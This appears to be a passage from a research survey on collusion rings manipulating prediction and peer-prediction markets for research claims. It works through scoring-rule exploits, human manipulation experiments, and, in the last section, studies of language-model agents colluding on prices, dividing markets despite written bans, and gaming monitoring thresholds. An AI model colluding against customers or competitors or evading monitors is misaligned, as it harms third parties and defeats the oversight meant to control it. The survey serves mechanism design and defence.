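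But two honest reviewers sometimes disagree, and they average only about $1.40 each. If they agree to say "confirmed" whatever they find, their reports always match and they get $1.54 each. Always saying "not confirmed" pays even more, but it would not help an author who wants a high price. Jurca and Faltings had shown earlier that in every scheme with two possible answers and a single comparison report, at least one constant answer pays better than honesty.

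When a market settles on the traders' own reports, the organiser pays a ring for lying, and the ring also collects its reward from outside the market. The ring would have to spend its own money to keep a price false if the market settled on real outcomes.

### Paying less for unanimity

To remedy this, Jurca and Faltings propose paying reviewers most when all but one of the others agree with them, which requires at least four reviewers. With the same evidence as before, if exactly two of the other three agree with a reviewer, their formula pays $6.29 for a report of "confirmed" and $12.37 for "not confirmed". A lone dissenter gets a token amount, and unanimous reviewers get nothing. Honest reviewers average $1.82, so a group that always says "confirmed" would earn more by reporting honestly.

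This result assumes that reviewers choose a strategy before they see the evidence, that all of them use the same strategy, and that they cannot pay each other. If they talk after seeing the evidence, no scheme can give them a strict incentive to be honest, because once a reviewer knows what the others will say, the answer that pays her most does not depend on what she found.

Reviewers can also defeat the scheme by assigning roles. Suppose three reviewers always say "confirmed" and the fourth always says "not confirmed". The three get $6.29 each and the fourth gets the token, an average of $4.72, and none of them gains by switching alone. A second version by Jurca and Faltings pays the token for unanimity instead. The fourth reviewer would then rather join the other three, so the assigned roles no longer hold. This works among people who meet once, but a ring that exchanges favours over many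 claims can rotate the losing role, which amounts to paying each other. Jurca and Faltings accept that no scheme can stop a coalition that includes everyone and shares its income.

In the second version with four reviewers, one honest reviewer is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium, provided that the others cannot pay each other. More generally, Jurca and Faltings conclude that deterring coalitions of more than a third of the reviewers becomes exponentially expensive. The organiser also has to know how large an outside reward a reviewer would get for lying, because the payments must scale with it.

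### Comparing agreement across claims

Dasgupta and Ghosh took a different route in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). If two reviewers agree only because they always say "confirmed", they will agree just as often when one is talking about claim A and the other about claim B. So the scheme subtracts that kind of agreement. In the general form that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe, a reviewer's score is:

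score = (1 if both give the same answer on the same claim, otherwise 0) − (how often their answers would match on different claims)

The argument that honest reports score best in these markets assumes that each reviewer gets exactly one private signal about each claim. But reviewers can also see who wrote each claim. Suppose ring members wrote half of the claims, and their claims are no better or worse than the rest. With the evidence from the plumber example, two reviewers who belong to the ring would score as follows.

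| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement across claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their evidence honestly | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Always say "confirmed" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Confirm the ring's claims, judge the rest honestly | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Confirm the ring's claims, reject all others | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes all the profit from giving the same answer on every claim, but not from answering according to who wrote the claim. Answers based on authorship vary from claim to claim and still match perfectly, so the formula scores them like the reports of two excellent reviewers. The scheme also gives the ring a new reason to reject outsiders' claims. Members who support each other but judge outsiders fairly earn less than honest reviewers, while members who reject every outsider earn almost three times as much.

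With these numbers, ring members score higher by following authorship than by reporting honestly whenever the ring wrote between 10% and 90% of the claims, provided they are matched with each other as reviewers often enough. A member who follows authorship scores zero on average against an honest outsider, so if the ring wrote half the claims, more than 36% of its members' comparisons must be with each other.

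Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that better formulas can't fix this in general. Their proof covers any scheme that uses only the participants' reports, works for three or more people, and does not rely on knowing in advance how the evidence is distributed. For every such scheme, there are situations in which all participants earn more by reporting an easily observed but irrelevant signal than by doing the work and telling the truth. Their example is students grading essays, who can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance.

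If authorship followed the same statistical pattern as careful judgements of quality, the scheme would pay the same for reports based on either, because payments depend only on the reports. But reading a name takes no effort. Removing the names would not solve the problem, because reviewers could agree to base their reports on any feature of the text, even a number computed from its wording. A ring would then have to put a recognisable mark in its claims to know which ones to support.

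### A market that closes on its last forecast

Comparing across claims requires many similar claims. Kong and Schoenebeck, among others, addressed single questions by paying people for improving on their peers' reports. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) turned this approach into a market that also combines everyone's information into one price.

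Paying out contracts at the closing price would not work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, calls a market like this a bubble, since its contracts have no value beyond what the next trader will pay. The review mentions one replication market whose organisers did pay out on final prices because the replications were taking too long. Its prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had expected ordinary settlement, so the result is not evidence of how people trade when they know contracts will pay out at the final price.

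The design by Srinivasan and colleagues works like this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds her own private evidence, and posts a new probability that the claim is true.
2. After every forecast, the market stops with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the test result.
4. The last k traders get a flat fee. Everyone before them gets paid for moving the price towards r.

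A trader who moves the price from p to p′ earns:

b · [r · ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))]

This is the LMSR payment with r in place of the outcome. A "confirmed" contract pays r dollars instead of one dollar or nothing.

The last forecast can stand in for the truth because the last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts. Without the gap of k traders, a trader could mislead the person she is scored against. In one of the paper's examples, a trader believes the probability is 49%, and the only trader after her has almost no evidence of his own. If she reports 99%, he will believe her and repeat it, which raises her score from −0.693 to −0.055. With enough independent evidence between her forecast and the last one, the lie has little effect on the final forecast. For evidence as good as the reviewers' in the plumber example, the paper's bound requires 13 later traders to keep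 her expectation of the final forecast within one percentage point of her own belief.

Under these rules, no trader gains by lying if all the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational, share the same starting beliefs, trade once each, and hold evidence that is independent given the truth. Standard prediction markets need much the same assumptions. A ring violates the independence assumption because its members' forecasts share a cause unrelated to the claim. Honest traders who believe those forecasts will pass the error on, and may add to it.

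Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that traders could also all post the same number regardless of their evidence. They argue that this has little appeal because the first trader would collect the entire gain from moving the opening price, and those who repeated that price would earn nothing. Independent traders would have little reason to join such a scheme, but a ring can share the money or take turns going first.

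The earlier ring (b = 100) paid 125.3 credits to push a price from 30 to 80 cents. If the market closes on a ring member's forecast of 80%, the ring's contracts pay 178.7 credits, so the expected loss of 58 credits under real settlement becomes a profit of 53. Even without an outside reward, the push breaks even if the ring expects a final price of about 56 cents. If honest traders always bring the price back to 30 cents, a ring member has to make the last forecast slightly more than half the time for the ring to break even.

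When a group controls all the forecasts, it earns most by pretending to be certain. Starting from 50 cents, it earns a total of 19 credits by closing the market at 80 cents and 64 credits by closing it at 99 cents. In a variant of the design that scores each trader against the forecast a fixed number of places later, traders who alternate between 0% and 100% can all earn unlimited amounts. This is one reason Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single final forecast.

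### An experiment with candy

Nobody has tested these schemes on authors judging each other's claims. Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the closest experiment in 2014, with 1,988 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and reported it in *Trick or Treat*. The workers played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the computer picked one of two houses with equal chance. M&M's made up 20% of the candy in one house and 70% in the other, and the rest was gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy from the chosen house and then reported its kind, truthfully or not. Players could see summaries of past reports but could not talk to each other.

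| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Where games ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Match one other player, M&M's pay $1.50 and gummy bears $1.20 | $0.91 | 46% all claiming M&M's, about 5% honest |
| Match one other player, both candies pay $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% all claiming gummy bears, under 4% honest |
| Four players, a lone dissenter gains from breaking unanimity | $0.90 | under 5% in a stable three-to-one split, none honest |
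| Four players, unanimity pays only $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% unanimous, none honest |

The last two rules, which follow the approach of Jurca and Faltings, discouraged unanimous answers, but no group settled on telling the truth. In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout.

Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck caution in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) that the candy task took almost no effort and that nobody had told the players about the honest equilibrium. Flat pay might do much worse where honest reporting takes hours of reading. Other evidence is more favorable to peer prediction. Gao, Mao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related scheme rewarded truthful answers. However, the candy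 players reached the uninformative agreement without talking to each other and with no stake in which answer won. A ring of authors would have the advantages of being able to talk and having a stake in the answer.

### How much outside checking restores the cost

A few trusted reviews can help, even if they are imperfect. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two schemes that check some reports against a trusted review. One pays for the remaining reports by peer prediction, and the other pays a flat amount for them. They show that, under mild conditions, flat pay needs no more checking than any peer-prediction scheme of this general kind they knew of. Flat pay also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is each reviewer's best choice whatever the others do. They report that a peer-grading system with flat pay and checks worked well over three years in a large class.

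Under the cross-claim score, paying for unchecked reports by peer prediction instead of at a flat rate can mean that the organiser has to check far more of them. Suppose a full point is worth 100 credits, studying a claim costs a reviewer 1 credit, and the trusted reviewer's evidence is as good as anyone's. A checked report then earns 18 credits on average if it is honest and nothing if it is based on authorship. With flat pay for unchecked reports, checking 5.6% of reports is enough to make honest work worthwhile. With peer prediction, reviewers who all follow authorship earn 50 credits each time nobody checks, so the organiser has to check 66% before honesty pays the group better.

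The 5.6% covers only the temptation to skip the reading. A ring member who supports a partner's claim also earns a favour in return. Let p be the share of reports checked, c the cost of studying a claim, v the value of the favour and L the loss from a dishonest report that gets checked. With flat pay, honesty is the better choice when:

p ≥ (c + v)/L

If the favour is worth 10 credits, the required share rises from 5.6% to 61%. Raising the value of a point to 1,000 credits lowers it to 6.1%, but reviewers then need ten times as much at stake on every checked report. Random replication audits can serve the same purpose in a market for research claims, with refunds replacing flat pay.

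## Laboratory and field experiments with human manipulators

A ring profits from an inflated price only while it lasts, so its profit depends on how quickly other traders bet the price back down. Formal models assume that these traders calculate correctly, but people in a real market may not. A 2004 review by the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little visible effect on prices beyond a short transition. The first laboratory studies found the same, but most later ones, which had better-equipped manipulators or many more markets, did not.

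### Manipulators whose influence other traders removed

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) had traders bid on an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told half the traders one amount it would not pay and told the other half the other, so the traders collectively had enough information to identify the correct amount. In some sessions, the experimenters paid certain traders a bonus based on the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push it up. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) recount in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the manipulation failed because the other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it.

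Of the laboratory bonuses, this one most resembles an author's outside reward, because it depends on the price itself. But Deck and colleagues point out that the manipulators had a free-rider problem, because they all gained from a higher price and each would have preferred the others to pay for it. A collusion ring can overcome that problem by refusing to support members who don't contribute.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who relied on the price. The observers watched the trading without taking part, then earned a fixed sum if they correctly guessed whether the asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader got a private hint that was right two times out of three. The manipulators all had the same target value and earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed it, in addition to their trading profits or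 losses. They tried to move prices, but the experimenters found no evidence that observers guessed less accurately. However, the guesses do not show whether an observer was 51% or 99% sure, and a funder might treat those two cases very differently.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argued that manipulation can make prices more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to end near a private target and faces a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from it. Other traders don't know the target but know its average value, so they correct for the average push and it has no effect on prices. Informed traders can profit from the random error that remains. A less predictable target makes studying the question more profitable, so more traders become informed and the price can become more accurate on average.

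The argument depends on traders being able to learn more and expecting to profit from it. The laboratory experiments described here don't test this, because the experimenters give traders fixed hints and don't let them buy better ones. For research claims, learning more means reading the work or repeating some of it, which may not be profitable when few claims are settled. A manipulator may then add pricing errors that nobody finds worth correcting.

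Correcting for the average push could also hurt honest authors. If traders mark down every new claim because some authors belong to rings, claims from authors outside any ring are priced too low, and those authors could recover the difference by joining one. This is an inference from the model, which has only one market and one manipulator.

### A rich manipulator with no trading losses to bear

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to give manipulation the best chance of succeeding. Eight traders, each with 300 units of experimental money, traded an asset worth 0 or 100 in 20 rounds of three minutes. They received hints as accurate as those in the study by Oprea and colleagues. Forecasters watched the trading and divided 100 units between the two outcomes, which showed how confident they were. The manipulation session had 30 forecasters, and one of four manipulators was active in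 16 of the 20 rounds.

The active manipulator knew the true value and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. Her trading results did not affect her pay. She earned $6.25 per round if forecasters put an average of 50 units on the wrong outcome, and $12.50 if they put everything on it. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be present but not in which rounds.

Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that all eight hints together would justify. The correlation was 0.59 in a session where the only change was that traders had more cash, and 0.02 with manipulators. Forecasters who had taken part in an earlier session did no better than chance. Novices did worse, and their bets had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth.

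The manipulators succeeded mostly by making prices uninformative, not by driving them to the wrong extreme. Average prices stayed closer to 50 than in other rounds. That is enough to hide an answer, but an author who wants funding needs a high price.

The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, while ordinary traders lost 9% of their starting money on average. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008) studied a robot manipulator in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*. Deck and colleagues report that a robot that always bought early and sold late made money too. It raised average prices only when the asset's value was low and some human traders knew it, and it had no significant effect on the last price. The earlier calculation of a ring's expected loss assumes that the ring trades from an honest price. If outsiders make mistakes that a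 ring can exploit, its real loss may be smaller.

The unaccepted orders still contained some information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and asks, and the balance between outstanding bids and asks helped to predict the asset's value. The forecasters who earned the most followed that balance and ignored prices. A basic LMSR market has no queue of orders, so its users would lack this clue. Deck and colleagues also ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator would learn to fake the balance.

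The comparison uses only one session per treatment, so all the prices under manipulation came from a single group of eight traders. Another group might have resisted the manipulation better.

### Suspicion does damage too

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 196 markets over 14 sessions of 12 people each. In each market, eight traders bought and sold three contracts, one for each possible state of the world, and only the contract for the true state paid out. As in the 2006 experiment, half of the traders could rule out one wrong state, and the other half could rule out the other. Four managers then saw the transaction prices and voted on a policy. Each gained 400 units if they adopted the policy that suited the true state, lost 400 if they adopted another, and got 100 if they kept the status quo.

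Two of the eight traders were potential manipulators. Each round, there was a 50% chance that they were active, meaning they would earn 1,000 units if the managers adopted one particular wrong policy. They started with the same money and contracts as everyone else and bore their own trading losses. In seven sessions, the experimenters announced before each round whether the manipulators were active. In the other seven, everyone else knew only that the chance was 50%.

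| Manipulators | Announced? | True state had the highest price | Right policy adopted | Manipulators' policy adopted | Status quo kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Yes | 93% | 93% | 2% | 2% |
| Inactive | No | 95% | 76% | 5% | 14% |
| Active | Yes | 75% | 59% | 21% | 14% |
| Active | No | 68% | 43% | 20% | 34% |

(When the manipulators were inactive, "manipulators' policy" means the one they would have favoured.)

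The manipulators rarely needed to make the wrong contract the most expensive. They could mislead the managers by buying enough of it to blur the difference in price. Active manipulators earned an average of 605 units a round with an announcement and 667 without one, compared with the 250 they could have earned by doing nothing if the managers chose correctly.

Prices were just as informative when manipulators were inactive but managers had not been told so, yet managers trusted the prices less. In those rounds, voting for the policy with the highest-priced contract would have earned a manager 374 units on average, compared with 237 based on managers' actual votes. When manipulators were active, following prices would still have beaten the status quo, but managers voted against the prices so often that they did worse than if they had ignored the market.

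A ring could therefore lead funders to discount accurate prices, which would harm even authors whose claims it never bids on. Choo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020), in which markets outperformed group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead, but people still reported more trust in the groups.

### How long a push lasts on a live platform

Laboratory markets last minutes, but Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured the effects of manipulation on prices over weeks. They used Manifold, a site where users create markets on almost anything and trade in a play currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed one bet in each market in the first group to raise the price by 5 percentage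 points, placed one in each market in the second to lower it by the same amount, and left the third group alone. The other traders did not know about the experiment, and the bets carried no information about the questions.

| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | about 10 points | – |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
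| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency to move, or $2 at the purchase rate. The average market had attracted 27 traders by the time they moved it, and automated programs that look for mispriced markets did much of the trading on the site.

Earlier field tests had found much faster corrections. Camerer (1998) placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Rhode and Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election and concluded that prices soon returned close to their previous levels. With so few bets, Rhode and Strumpf had much less chance of detecting a small effect that lasted for weeks.

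The commentary *When Will Manipulation of Public Prediction Markets Begin to Work?* compares a manipulator to someone who rents a price instead of buying it, and predicts that the rent will rise as the error attracts informed traders. On Manifold, however, the correction slowed, with traders closing a quarter of the gap in the first week and only another 6% of it over the next three weeks.

We can apply these rates to the earlier ring, with b = 100, an honest price of 30 cents and an outside reward of 20 credits per unit of price. Pushing the price to 35 cents earns the author 1 credit if the price holds, and costs the ring an expected 0.56 credits if every claim is settled. If the push faded as on Manifold, a reward based on the price a week later would be worth 0.75 credits, more than the cost. A reward based on the price after 60 days would be worth 0.56 credits, and the ring would break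 even. If only one claim in ten is settled and the rest are refunded, the expected cost falls below 0.06 credits, about a tenth of the 60-day reward. Waiting two months to read the price would do little to deter small pushes on claims that are rarely settled.

Larger price manipulations may fade faster. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of theirs lasted partly because the price still looked plausible after a 5-point move, whereas a very large move might not convince anybody.

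They repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for US dollars, with 4-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. The raised markets stayed above the lowered ones on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with trades in the previous day, traders closed 43% of the gap in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money markets. The cash sample is too small to show which kind of market corrects faster, but the effect clearly persisted with real money.

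### Why the results differ

More potential opponents seem to help correct manipulated prices. In the main Manifold experiment, traders closed 33% of the gap within a week in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the others. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, they closed 37%. But Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign traders to markets at random, so something else about popular questions might explain the difference.

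Honest traders' knowledge matters as well as their number. Choo and colleagues ran markets in which six honest traders faced two manipulators. By their analysis, once the manipulators bid up the wrong contract, only two of the six had the information to tell it from the right one. The other four saw two contracts with similar prices and had no grounds for selling either. A new research claim could easily have fewer than two informed sceptics.

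Traders who lack their own information may also treat the price as evidence. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push then lasts longer, because these traders revise their beliefs towards the manipulated price instead of betting against it. To test this, Rasooly and Rozzi compared questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, with questions that did not. Traders closed 47% of the gap in a week when they could look up a second estimate, and 23% when they couldn't. The difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.096), but it fits the racetrack result, since regular bettors probably agree roughly on what the odds should be.

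The manipulator's wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Deck and colleagues gave their manipulators extra money, perfect information and freedom from trading losses all at once, so their results don't show which advantage mattered. The manipulators in Choo and colleagues' study had none of these advantages and still did harm, but they did have a large outside reward. Getting their favoured policy instead of the right one was worth 1,400 units to each of them, while a trader's starting cash and contracts were worth 250 in total. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which inflation depends on the size of the outside reward relative to the money at risk in the market.

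Warning people that manipulation was possible was not enough to prevent it. Among these researchers, only Choo and colleagues varied the warning while keeping the rest of the design fixed. Announcing that manipulators were active raised the share of markets that priced the true state highest from 68% to 75%, still far below the 93% in markets without manipulators. In the 2006 experiment, traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push prices and could correct for it. A ring's purchases are harder to discount because the buyers' motives are hidden.

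The forecasters and managers had to act before anyone revealed the answer, so settlement could make the manipulators lose money on their bad trades but could not undo the decisions. A funder who pays out on a price before a replication has the same problem.

### Groups that trade favours

No known experiment has let authors trade on their own studies, or let manipulators repay each other with support for different claims. Deck and colleagues used one manipulator at a time. The two manipulators in Choo and colleagues' markets wanted the same policy and each earned the bonus directly, so neither needed to do the other a favour. Every contract in these laboratory markets also settled within minutes. Nobody has tested how people manipulate, or resist manipulation, when most claims will never settle.

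The closest real-world case of a coordinated group comes from the 1999 Berlin state election. *When Predictions Become News* describes an email in which a party's local headquarters urged members to bet in a prediction market whose prices a large newspaper, the *Tagesspiegel*, published daily. Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel studied the episode in 2004, and Deck and colleagues cite it as a case in which manipulation moved prices, though only briefly. Rasooly and Rozzi caution that such historical cases are hard to judge because nobody knows what the prices would have been without the manipulation. Party members also shared a goal, so they did not depend on anyone returning a favour.

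Rings might have more lasting effects than the single bets that Rasooly and Rozzi placed on Manifold. They think their experiment understates the danger, because a manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the size of the bets to avoid suspicion. A ring could easily do both, since several members buy each claim.

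## Collusion among AI agents in experiments and on live platforms

The manipulators in those experiments were people or simple robots, whereas author agents are AI systems. Recent experiments have found AI agents settling into arrangements that benefit them at other people's expense. Most put the agents in charge of competing firms. None let them trade support for each other's research claims, so any conclusion about rings drawn from these results is an inference.

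### Agents that set prices

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language models sell identical products that cost the sellers $1 a unit. Each agent set a price every round, using a prompt that listed its cost, its goal, its plan from the previous round and up to 100 rounds of past prices, sales and profits. The prompt did not include the formula for demand. The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

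With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47, at which neither could earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist would charge $1.92. "Patient" agents were instructed to give next round's profit a weight of 0.95, and "shortsighted" agents were instructed to ignore it.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shortsighted | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
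| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one shortsighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| One patient, one Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |
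| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | never |

(Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the last round, averaged over runs. Q-learning is an older method that keeps a table of how well each price has paid.)

The figures for three or more sellers understate how far prices rose, because Keppo and colleagues compare all prices with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Three agents charged 46% above these prices, four charged 23% above and five charged 15% above. Collusion still weakened as the group grew beyond three, but less sharply than in the published percentages.

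The three-seller price of $2.00 is also hard to interpret, because it is both exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge in this game and twice the cost. The agents may have found the most profitable joint price, or they may have just doubled their cost.

A check with GPT-5-mini, a closed OpenAI model, shows that a high price need not reflect skilful collusion. Over five runs, two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. Under the game's demand formula, two sellers earn only 7% more than the competitive profit when both charge $2.31, but 47% more when both charge $1.80. Shortsighted GPT-5-mini agents priced too low, charging $1.05 and earning about a tenth of the competitive profit.

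### A written ban and a ban with fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules could stop agents from dividing a market. Two firms each decided how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by each leaving one good mostly to the other. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market became compared with competitive play. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

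| Rules | Mean score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44% |
| Public rules with warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 6% |

In the last condition, a program monitored the firms' output and applied penalties from a published list. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could reach 100%. Each firm saw a notice of its current status every round. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of penalties alone was seldom enough to deter the firms.

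The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the program penalised specialisation and concentration, the same two things the score measured. Neither the program nor the score would have detected firms that found a less visible way to coordinate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

Under their deterrence condition, the chance of a penalty times its size must at least equal the gain from colluding. A ring member in the earlier example receives 10 credits from each exchange and pays 5.8, for a net gain of 4.2. If the organiser catches one exchange in ten, the penalty must be at least 42 credits.

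Written bans had different effects in the two studies. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. In the market-division game, a longer written ban raised the mean score of paired GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. This may be because an agent can obey a ban on high prices by charging less, whereas dividing a market can look like ordinary specialisation. Buying a partner's claim can also look like ordinary trading, so a ban on exchanging favours may not work either.

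They also differ on whether a mix of agents protects the market. Without rules, mixed pairs scored between 2.93 and 3.60, and same-model pairs between 2.80 and 3.20, so using models from different companies did not help. Keppo and colleagues, however, disrupted collusion by pairing a language model with a Q-learning program, which works very differently. Using several suppliers may therefore do little to protect a research market whose author agents all run on language models.

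### Whether anyone punishes a cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) argue that high prices alone cannot establish collusion, because a cartel holds only if its members punish those who cheat. To test for punishment, they copy a running market, including all the random draws to come, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round. They then compare the rival's behaviour in the two markets. Even a rival that only maximises its current profit partly matches a price cut, so they count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and makes the first seller's cut unprofitable.

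In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, against several kinds of opponent, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Agents trained against their own copies learned to charge a fixed markup that kept prices close to the competitive level, and they ignored their rival. Agents trained against an opponent that copied their last price learned to keep prices high. When paired with copies of themselves, these agents earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, but neither agent reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so either could earn more by undercutting the other.

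Agents trained against an opponent that often undercut them learned to match its price cuts. One such pair earned 1.49 times the competitive profit and charged almost exactly the same prices as the pair that never reacted. But these agents matched a 10% cut in full, which made the cut unprofitable. This happened in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate. They learned to copy a rival's price because doing so was profitable in training, and the copying also happened to protect a cartel.

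Of nine prompted pricing agents without this training, only GPT-5.2 punished, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Keppo and colleagues quote their agents on the need to avoid price wars, but Tran and Yu's results suggest giving such statements little weight.

Many agents seemed to follow fixed rules. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which changes nothing strategically, six of seven results for open-weight models shifted. Their trained agents also often settled on a price of exactly twice their cost, which makes a fixed rule a more plausible explanation for the $2.00 price in the three-seller game.

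Tran and Yu also ran a trading market. Traders who know an asset's value can collude in such a market by trading less aggressively, because large orders move the price against all of them. No untrained agent punished a rival for trading more unless its prompt told it to. When Qwen3-8B traders could send one message a round, about 80% of their messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another cheated.

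The trained agents also missed a more profitable strategy. A costly price war would have stopped the opponent's undercutting for ten rounds, but agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances and never learned it. When Tran and Yu forced agents to start a price war in one of every ten responses during training, they did learn it, but mostly only for situations like those where it had been forced.

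A favour in a ring resembles that price war because the agent gives up money now and benefits only if another agent responds later. Author agents may therefore be slow to discover favour trading by trial and error. They would not need to discover it if an owner wrote the arrangement into their prompts.

### Holding a price compared with buying a claim

Sellers collude by not undercutting each other, whereas ring members have to spend money on each other's claims. A seller therefore risks little by trying to cooperate. If two sellers both charge $1.80 and one undercuts by the most profitable amount, it earns about 11% more that round, and the other still earns roughly the competitive profit. A ring member whose favour isn't returned ends up 5.8 credits worse off on average than if it had never joined.

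The sellers and the ring also differ in how much weight their members must put on the next round. If undercutting leads to permanent competition, the sellers need a weight of only about 0.26 to keep the price at $1.80. The ring needs 0.58 when one claim in ten is settled, but less as settlement becomes rarer, because favours then cost members less. Below a settlement probability of about 4.5%, the ring is easier to sustain than the high price, and at 1% it needs a weight of only 0.06.

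Members must also notice when a partner cheats. Keppo and colleagues model sellers who detect cheating with probability ρ. The same reasoning applied to favours, with c as the cost of giving one and v as the benefit of receiving one, gives:

δ ≥ c / (c + ρ(v − c))

If partners notice only half of the missing favours, the required weight δ rises from 0.58 to 0.74. This fits the pricing experiment, where hiding one agent's past prices from the other cut the price increase from 22% to 7%.

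The effect of group size among pricing agents may not apply to rings of authors. A seller that undercuts takes customers from every rival, and rivals that cut their prices in response also hurt each other. Ring members can stop buying a cheat's claims and keep supporting everyone else's, if they can see who bought what. Position limits also give a ring a reason to add members, which pricing agents do not have.

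### Coordinated accounts on live platforms

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents, who wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They classed 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, as showing signs of coordination. An agent counted if it met at least one of four criteria:

- it posted the same text as an agent with a different name
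- it was active in mostly the same ten-minute windows as another agent
- its name belonged to a numbered series, the largest of which had 141 members
- it replied to its own posts

Zhang and colleagues overstate their evidence when they say on their project page that single operators control these clusters. Self-replies alone account for 1,183 agents, and an agent can reply to itself without help from anyone. Only 20 agents met three or more criteria. The largest group posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 agent names, but the text looks like a fixed command for creating a crypto token, which separate owners who wanted the token might have posted. The numbered names are stronger evidence of a common operator.

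If one operator ran these accounts, they would be Sybil identities and would have no need to trade favours. The operator may also be a person. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, and that people could post as agents with a simple web request. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which also suggests that people were closely involved.

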